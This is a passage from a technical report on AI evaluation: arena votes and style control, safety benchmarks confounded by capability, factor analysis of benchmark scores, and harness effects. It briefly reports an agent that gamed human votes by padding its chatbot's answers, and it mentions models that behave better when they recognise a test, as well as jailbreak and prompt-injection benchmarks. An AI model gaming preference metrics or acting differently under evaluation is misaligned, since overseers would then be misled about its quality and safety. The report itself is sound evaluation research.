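Individual models can move much further in the rankings when more models are compared. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When they adjusted for formatting alone, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.985 with the old ones, but one version of Mistral Large still fell from 3rd place to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When they also adjusted for length, readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 models moved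 by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48.

The estimate for each feature depended on which others were in the equation. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature, 19% when the other formatting features were included, and 11% when length and language were added too. These percentages are not comparable with Arena's coefficients because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between two answers, while Arena used the relative difference.

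The link between formatting and votes was also weaker in longer conversations. In the formatting-only equation, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may also differ in what they ask.

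### Where one score per model fails

Even with style added, the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that one score per model can predict every match-up. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, then A must lead C by 100, however similar the models are. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes. The results of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B against the same other models predicted that the 70B model would win 60.3% of the non-tied votes between the two. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes.

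To measure this effect across all models, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score gap by a number k:

P(A beats B) = σ(k(βA − βB))

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. It was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from one generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The estimate for versions of one model falls to 1.21 when the fit includes ties. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave similar results.

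The economist Gerard Debreu described a possible reason in 1960. When people choose between two recordings of the same piece of music, they compare the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. In the Arena data, similarity in wording and formatting predicted the effect better than similarity in meaning. Bakshi and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that voters disagree about traits related models share.

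Correcting for kinship between models hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. But the uncorrected ratings put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, so a developer who uses them to compare a new version with the old one will underestimate the difference. Style control doesn't solve this, because it adds a term to the score gap, while kinship multiplies the gap. Collecting direct votes between the two versions does solve it. In simulations, about 260 votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly 3 points.

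### What style control removes

Adjusting for length gives a fairer measure of quality only if length wins votes without making answers more useful. Suppose two thirds of the 2024 length coefficient reflects extra information in the longer answers. Then only 14 of the 43 points in the earlier example are undeserved, but the adjustment removes all 43. This is over-adjustment, or controlling for a variable that carries part of what the score should measure. Length is partly a mediator, because a better model may win votes by covering more of the question.

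The French votes suggest that longer answers often do contain more content. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation more length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer ones. This makes sense if short answers often leave out something the voter wanted. A single length coefficient is therefore too small for short answers and too large for long ones.

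In the first stage of RSI Arena, the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After its agent had seen the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens and the chatbot's adjusted rating went from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 below. The adjustment should have cancelled any benefit from length alone, so either the added text was useful or the equation understates how much people dislike very short answers. The chatbot's results on capability benchmarks barely improved. Developers may also pad their chatbots' answers. Huang and colleagues report that one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt and training data to produce longer answers.

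Some people would not adjust for style at all. A chapter of *The RLHF Book*, which is about training models on human feedback, argues that style is intertwined with information and valuable in itself. It attributes Llama 3's high Arena scores to a more fun personality and counts that as a real benefit to users. The unadjusted rating is better for predicting which chatbot people will enjoy using.

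Voters and automatic judges can reward style at the expense of accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models, which developers train to predict people's choices, score longer answers higher even when they are no better than shorter ones. Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that language models acting as judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. Agreement between human votes and such judges is therefore weak evidence that either measures quality. In the first stage of RSI Arena, scores on WildBench, which a language model grades, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the unadjusted human ratings, but some of that agreement could come from both rewarding the same style.

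Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests that do not depend on votes and found that adjusting for style did not improve agreement. It should have done so if style control removed only bias. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.717 before adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. These differences are too uncertain to show that adjustment made the ranking worse, and the index did not include GPT-5.3, one of the models that moved most.

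An adjusted rating still reflects any style features that nobody measured. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to Arena's list of features because recent models had become more expressive. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better answers, so adjusting for tone could also remove some of the effect of quality from the rating. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar arena that also controls for loading time. In the French study, winning was more strongly associated with variety of vocabulary, which Arena's original list leaves out, than with length.

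The adjusted rating is best read as predicting the result of a hypothetical contest where the two answers match on every measured feature. In the second stage of RSI Arena, NVIDIA Instruct led the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points before adjustment but trailed it by 7 afterward (1,054 to 1,061). Yet in one round of direct contests between the two, people chose NVIDIA Instruct 39 times and the other chatbot 18 times.

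Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and testing the effect of style by randomly varying how the same content is presented. This is easy with bold text, which can be removed without changing a word, but harder with length, because shortening an answer usually removes information.

### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks have the same problem, except that the correlated factor is general capability rather than answer length. A more capable model understands more of what it reads and follows instructions more reliably, so it may score higher on a safety test even if its developer has done nothing to make it less willing to cause harm.

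In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' scores on safety benchmarks correlate with their general capability. They combined each model's results on several capability benchmarks into a single number, using the component that captures the most variation between models, and then correlated this number with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. Where the correlation is high, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

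A high correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the safety score to rise. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, so release date could account for some of the link. Capability can also improve safety. For example, an agent that cannot understand an email will not notice a malicious instruction in it. As with length, adjusting for capability may therefore remove part of what the test should measure.

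*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. R-Judge tests how well a model can judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes. The study began with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

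R-Judge's correlation with general capability depended on how Wang and colleagues scored it. The benchmark's main score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16 on the same answers. F1 is also seriously flawed because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

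Correlations from small samples can also be misleading. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models but fell to 0.16 when the sample grew to twenty. The correlation between safety on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 among eighteen.

### Differences between developers

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues extended part of the audit to 41 models from 12 organisations. They measured each model's capability and two kinds of safe behaviour. One was avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, where a model may behave better if it recognises the test. The other was resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with forbidden requests.

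Across all the models, capability had a correlation of −0.16 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 0.34 with resisting jailbreaks. These figures mix the effect of capability with differences between developers, so Wang and colleagues also calculated correlations within each of the six developers that had at least four models. These averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, but they were positive for some developers and negative for others.

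Wang and colleagues then removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted and compared what was left across seven organisations. The effect of organisation, on a scale from 0 (no difference between organisations) to 1 (organisations account for all the variation), was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. With any one organisation left out, the first figure stayed between 0.27 and 0.39 and the second between 0.41 and 0.69. Safety training may explain these differences, but so may abilities that MMLU and GPQA do not measure. Most organisations also contributed only a few models.

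According to both studies, a safety score can reflect general capability, as R-Judge's F1 does. In the newer results, the link between capability and safety depends on the behaviour, the scoring rule and the developer, so capability is less useful as a general explanation. In the original sample, more capable models did better on customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). The second correlation was much weaker in the larger sample, although the change could be due to chance. If the relationship really differs between developers, using the same estimate of capability's effect to adjust every model's safety score will overcorrect some models and undercorrect others.

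### Which benchmarks still predict jailbreak resistance

A safety benchmark may still be useful after adjustment if it predicts safe behaviour on a different test. To check this, Wang and colleagues ranked the models on capability, the benchmark and jailbreak resistance. They used capability to predict each of the other two rankings, then correlated the prediction errors. A positive correlation means that models that did better on the benchmark than their capability predicted also tended to resist jailbreaks better than predicted. This analysis included only the older models because the newer ones had not been run on the four benchmarks.

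| Benchmark | Models | Adjusted correlation with jailbreak resistance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 19 | 0.72 | 0.17 to 0.97 |
| InjecAgent | 21 | 0.21 | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| R-Judge (specificity) | 20 | −0.11 | −0.73 to 0.56 |

Only AgentHarm had a clear link with jailbreak resistance. The intervals for the other two are so wide that a useful link is still possible. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few for an estimate. AgentHarm's link is less surprising because both it and the jailbreak test measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

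The AgentHarm result also depends on which models completed the test. Two models had no valid AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks in the table, but on InjecAgent it followed the malicious instructions in about two thirds of its valid responses.

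## Common factors inferred from benchmark scores

Both studies of safety benchmarks summarised general capability in a single number, which assumes that different benchmarks largely reflect one underlying ability. Researchers can check this assumption by looking for common factors in the scores. The methods come from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor of intelligence.

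### From a table of scores to factors

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that an exam marked in percent and a rating in the thousands count equally. The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose that two mathematics tests and two programming tests give these correlations:

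| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Code 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Code 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The correlations are also higher within a subject than between subjects, so models specialise somewhat.

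Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, where the squared weights must add up to 1. In this example, each test gets a weight of 0.5. The variance of this sum, called its eigenvalue, is 3. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the four columns have a total variance of 4 and the first component accounts for 75% of it. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Here it is mathematics minus programming, with an eigenvalue of 0.6, or 15% of the total. The last two components, with eigenvalues of 0.2 each, contrast the two tests within a subject.

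Factor analysis instead fits an equation of the kind used throughout this report, except that the factors are unknown:

score on a test = exposure 1 × factor 1 + exposure 2 × factor 2 + … + residual

Factor analysts call the exposures loadings. Factor analysis assumes that the residuals of different tests are uncorrelated, so the factors must account for all the correlations between tests. Anything peculiar to one test, such as odd wording or errors in the answer key, goes into that test's residual. PCA has no such residual, so these peculiarities end up in the components.

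In the example, two factors reproduce the table. The general factor has an exposure of about 0.84 on every test, and the second factor has an exposure of 0.32 on the mathematics tests and −0.32 on the programming tests. The correlation between the two mathematics tests is then 0.84² + 0.32², or about 0.8, and the correlation between mathematics and programming is 0.84² − 0.32², or about 0.6. Together the factors account for 80% of the variance of each test, which is called the common variance. The general factor accounts for 87.5% of this common variance, while the first component of the same table accounts for 75% of the total variance. Published studies use both kinds of percentage, which makes their results hard to compare.

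A different pair of factors fits the table equally well. One factor affects only the mathematics tests and the other only the programming tests, each with an exposure of 0.89, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between tests in the same subject is then 0.89², or about 0.8, and between tests in different subjects it is 0.89 × 0.75 × 0.89, or about 0.6. Statisticians call the move from one description to the other a rotation. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique one, as here, lets them correlate. Software usually looks for a rotation that gives each test a large exposure to one factor and small exposures to the rest, because such factors are easier to name. The first description has a dominant general factor and the second has two equally important skills that tend to go together, but no further analysis of the same table could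 tell us which is right.

### How many factors to keep

Real tables also contain correlations that are due to chance, so an analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding factors. A rule named after Henry Kaiser keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1, meaning it accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, uses simulation instead. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size and calculates their eigenvalues. In the usual version, the analyst keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is higher than the first eigenvalue of 95% of the random tables, then compares the second factor with the second eigenvalues in the same way, and so on.

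Kaiser's rule keeps too many factors when a table has nearly as many tests as models. With 60 models and 44 tests, random numbers alone would usually produce a largest eigenvalue above 3. Parallel analysis can keep too few factors when the general factor is strong, because the eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests and a strong general factor leaves little variance for the others. The correlations in the example require two factors, but the second eigenvalue is only 0.6. Parallel analysis would keep only the general factor, because the second eigenvalue in random tables stays near or above 1 however many models there are.

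### Three factors, eight factors and one

The first studies of language models used methods much like those for human tests. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models in 2023, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension was the largest factor, accounting for 33% of the common variance, and its correlation with the logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in it) was 0.70. The three-factor equation fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, perhaps because the sample was small.

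A year later, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models. They first tried to explain the scores using groups of abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the fit was not acceptable. A general factor combined with a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge did fit. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, and the benchmarks' average loading on it was 0.81.

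Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They named each factor, such as long-document comprehension or graduate-level reasoning, based on the tasks with the highest loadings. Some groupings are unexpected. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions with factual answers, but they interpret GPQA's factor as graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA's as long-document comprehension. A summarisation test shares a factor with a mathematics test, possibly because both require exactness.

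The evidence for eight separate skills is weaker than these names suggest. Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors using Kaiser's rule, which is very lenient for a table of this shape, and a requirement that the factors together cover 85% of the variance. Some of the factors are also weak. The highest exposure to the one called social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so it accounts for at most 14% of the variance of any task. The factors changed little when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models or any single task, which supports the eight. But each reduced sample still contained most of the same models, so patterns due to chance would also partly survive this check.

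Maimon and colleagues also compared factor analysis with PCA. For 13 models with Chatbot Arena ratings, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for the average from PCA and about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. Factor scores may still be useful for describing a model's strengths, but this comparison gives no reason to prefer them to a plain average as a measure of overall quality.

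With parallel analysis and fewer benchmarks, the number of factors fell back to one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the total variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and that every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on it. The same study adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models. Among the ten models that took them, the average result correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but one test, in which models complete visual patterns, correlated at only 0.09 with that benchmark average. The general factor of the standard benchmarks therefore does not extend to every mental task, although ten models are too few to say much about a single test.

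### Claudiness

For *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research institute Epoch AI applied PCA to the benchmarks in its collection that were created in 2023 or later. The first component captures about half of the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks with the largest weights, they range from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

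The second component was on the borderline of what parallel analysis would attribute to chance. Its largest positive weights are on tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as doing office work (0.42) or operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). It has negative weights on video understanding (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, while the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. A low score means that a model is relatively better at vision and mathematics than at acting as an agent. It does not mean that the model is weak, because the second component is uncorrelated with the first.

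A general component would appear whether one ability governed all the tests or developers improved many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic has focused on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### Why the counts differ

Different rules for choosing the number of factors can give different counts for the same data. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026, not the trading study by Zhu and colleagues) applied several rules to one table of 12 benchmarks. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both kept one factor. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters, selected four. When there is a strong general factor, this criterion can add a factor that explains very little variance because it slightly improves the fit.

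A factor can appear only if several tests share it, so the choice of benchmarks matters. Maimon and colleagues included at least eight tests of reading and summarising, enough to form a factor of their own. The ten benchmarks used by Haznitrama and colleagues could have produced such a factor only if several of them tested the same thing. Epoch's collection includes video and computer use, so it could reveal differences between developers that would not show up in written exams.

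The correlations depend on which models are sampled. If a sample ranges from tiny models to the best available, the strong ones will beat the weak ones at almost everything, and all the correlations will be high. Among models of similar strength, differences in specialisation affect the correlations more. A larger sample also lowers the threshold for keeping a factor in parallel analysis, because chance correlations shrink as the number of models grows. Kearns used 4,395 models and kept five factors for 19 sets of questions.

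Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, and researchers handle the gaps differently. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. If a missing Claude score is filled mainly from other Claude models, this method could make the Claude family look more distinctive than it is. Zhu excluded every model with a gap, which reduced the sample from 421 models to 96. Few models had scores on three of the four benchmarks most relevant to Zhu's question, so the remaining sample consists of the models that the leaderboard's operators chose to run on them.

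### Model size and the general factor

A model's parameter count, which has no equivalent in human test-takers, is often public and predicts its scores on many tests. Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. To test this, he used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The questions range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects as people swap them.

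The average correlation between these sets was 0.64. When Kearns predicted each model's scores from its size and subtracted the predictions, the average correlation between the remainders was 0.48. Size therefore explains part of what the tests have in common, but models of the same size still differ in general performance.

Kearns then built size into the factor analysis. In his structured capabilities model, each factor depends on size:

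factor = weight × log(parameters) + remainder

The factors then determine the scores in the usual way, with a residual for each test. The first equation comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from a model's size or training, and the second from psychology. Kearns also changed the scale of the scores, because accuracy rises slowly near the level of guessing and again near 100%. If c is the accuracy that guessing would give, the new score is, apart from constants,

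log[(accuracy − c) / (1 − accuracy)]

On a test with four options, c is 0.25, so an accuracy of 62.5%, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes log(0.375/0.375), or zero.

Kearns changed the scale of the scores and included model size in the equation. With neither change, the largest factor had 72% of the common variance, and size predicted 47% of the differences between models on that factor. With both changes, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and mainly a proxy for size. However, when he changed only the scale, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new scale split the general factor, so the split is not evidence that size had produced that factor. The shares also depend on rotation, because Kearns allowed his factors to correlate. In the example of mathematics and programming,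 the same table gives shares of 87.5% and 12.5% with a general factor, or 50% each with two correlated skills.

Adding size improved the two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters but made the other measures slightly worse. Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis. He fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on that set and tested it on the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his factors, 1.47 with principal component analysis (PCA) and 3.56 with size alone. His factors predicted better than PCA on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single set accounts for 70% of it. Both methods therefore predicted much better than size alone, but the data do not show that factor analysis predicts new tests better than PCA does.

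### Removing the effect of release date

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date in place of size. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Each row is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data, although the only proof of the timing is the computer's own file record.

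The first hypothesis, that one factor would account for more than half of the common variance, held. When Zhu extracted three factors from the 96 complete rows, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. This test is only informative with more than one factor, because a single factor would account for 100% by definition. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance.

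The score on this first factor rose with release date, which predicted about half of the differences between configurations (R² = 0.505). To see how much of the general factor was a shared trend over time, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark:

score = constant + slope × release date + residual

Zhu then repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The general factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, which suggests that the trend accounts for part of the general factor but not all of it.

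The drop of 14.9 points missed the threshold of 15, so Zhu reports the hypothesis as not supported. The miss means little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which includes both zero and more than twice the estimate. Zhu also based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, in which accounting for size reduced the largest factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu acknowledges the mistake but kept the threshold because it had been fixed in advance.

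The result also depends on what counts as a separate model. With one row for each of 89 base models, the adjustment lowered the first factor's share by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Among 58 configurations with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The drop can be smaller with both adjustments because the share is a ratio, and removing the effect of compute can also reduce the variance in the smaller factors.

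Release date is a proxy for everything that newer models tend to have, including better algorithms and training data as well as more familiarity with popular tests, so removing its effect also removes real progress. If scores on a test rise by 10 points a year, a model that scores 50 this year and one that scores 60 next year will have the same residual. They rank equally in the adjusted table even if the newer one can solve problems that the older one cannot. The adjusted scores are useful for comparing models with similar release dates, as buyers usually have to do, but they can't show how much of the progress between dates was genuine. Measuring that requires experiments like the one by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who gave old and new models the same extra training before testing them again.

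### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Zhu mainly asked whether tests of paid work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Four of the twelve benchmarks test such work. GDPval compares the quality of professional work, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests agents on command-line tasks, τ³-Banking tests banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversations with a simulated customer. If these four measure a distinct ability, one might expect them to form their own factor.

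Zhu's chosen rule, parallel analysis, kept only one factor both before and after the adjustment for date, so it found no separate economic factor. Before the adjustment, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, which left only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second factor would have needed almost two thirds of this remainder to pass, so a real but modest economic factor had little chance of being kept.

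When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest exposure to the same one. But so did Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience (0.69), a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, so the factor is hard to interpret as economic ability alone. It also correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two factors.

In a second test, Zhu checked whether several factors predict an economic benchmark better than one overall score does. Zhu hid each economic benchmark's column in turn and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. Zhu derived the factors for each group from only the other four groups, so the hidden results could not influence them. Zhu then predicted the hidden scores once from the average of the other eleven benchmarks and once from three factors. Both predictions used ridge regression, a form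 of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

The average alone predicted 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors predicted 81%. The table shows each benchmark's exposure to the supposed economic factor and how much using three factors reduced the mean squared error. Scores are in standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Exposure after date adjustment | Reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
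|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.84 | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 1.01 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.50 | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | – | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

An exposure can exceed 1 when factors correlate. Overall, error fell by 0.037, about a sixth of the error that remained with the average alone. The reduction was almost the same with one row per base model, and error still fell when Zhu used two, four or five factors instead of three.

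The result reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predict by dividing the data at thresholds. Using three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Both methods also predicted worse than ridge regression when given only the average, so they may have had too little data to make use of three inputs. Even so, the advantage of several factors holds only if the relationships are close to linear.

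The results of Zhu's two tests are compatible because a factor may carry too little variance to pass parallel analysis and still slightly improve predictions. The improvement was not specific to economic benchmarks, since three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by 0.048 on average, more than for the economic four. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three also remained available as predictors. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would be necessary to test whether they contain information that the academic benchmarks lack.

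Some of the gain may come from better weighting of the benchmarks rather than from measuring several abilities. The plain average gives all eleven benchmarks equal weight, while a regression on three factors can give more weight to the benchmarks that best predict the hidden one. A single well-weighted score might capture part of the same advantage. Zhu tried the first factor by itself, and it predicted only 11% of the variance. But this was not a fair trial of a general factor, because the scoring formula removes much of what each factor shares with the others.

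### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A complete table is a luxury, because old models have rarely taken new tests and new models no longer take old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to compare models without filling in the gaps. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assigns one number to each model and two to each benchmark:

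score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same function that Chatbot Arena uses to turn a gap between two ratings into a probability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability and is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has one of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the equation predicts a score of σ(4 × −0.23), or 28%, for GPT-4o and σ(4 × 0.65), or 93%, for GPT-5. On a much easier benchmark, both would score near 100%, but their capability estimates can still differ if other benchmarks separate them.

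Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models have taken benchmarks from both sets. For example, if a third model took both an old benchmark and a new one, its scores help estimate how much harder the new one is. Ho and colleagues call this stitching, and it lets them track progress over a longer period than any single benchmark could cover.

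The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index uses a different scale but the same method. Differences between models are meaningful on either scale, but it makes no sense to say one model is 50% more capable than another.

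This method assumes a single dimension of capability, so the evidence for a general factor is how well one number per model predicts the scores, not the existence of the index. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, and specialisation could explain some of the remaining variation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. These residuals agree with the Claudiness component but do not independently confirm it, because both analyses use essentially the same data. A developer choosing a model for programming would learn more from the residuals than from a small difference in the index.

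The estimates also depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would make its questions count about twice as much, without any new testing. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them and those scores provide little information about difficulty. Many scores come from outside sources that ran different models with different software. The equation has no term for that software, so some of the software's effect may be included in the estimate of a model's capability.

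## Separating the model from the software around it

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness or, in some papers, a scaffold. The model only produces text. The harness chooses what the model sees at each step and carries out the actions it requests, such as running a program or clicking a button. It may also shorten the record of earlier steps, retry after errors and decide when to stop. If two agents differ in both model and harness, we can't tell from their scores alone whether the model or the harness made the difference.

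### The crossed experiment

In a crossed experiment, researchers run every model in every harness on the same tasks, several times each. They can then split each score into five parts:

score = mean + model + harness + interaction + run noise

Suppose that two models have these average scores in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 44 | 42 |
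| Average | 45 | 57 | 51 |

The overall mean is 51. Model A averages 60, so its model term is +9, and harness 2 averages 57, so its harness term is +6. Adding both terms to the mean gives a predicted score of 66 for model A in harness 2. The pair averages 70, and the extra 4 points are the interaction. If a single run of this pair scores 72, its run noise is +2.

The model term shows which model does better on average across these harnesses, and the harness term shows which harness does better on average across these models. The interaction shows whether the benefit of a harness depends on the model. Here it does, since harness 2 adds 20 points to model A but only 4 to model B. Run noise is how much a score would change if someone repeated the run. Analysts compare the terms by averaging their squares. Here the squares are 81, 36 and 16, so, leaving out run noise, the model accounts for 61%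 of the variance, the harness for 27% and the interaction for 12%.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model-harness pair attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 attempts in all. The servers, time limit and tasks stayed the same across harnesses. They averaged the scores for each kind of task in each run, then split the variance of these averages as follows, in percent.

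| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Finding facts in long records | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Hospital administration in a browser | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

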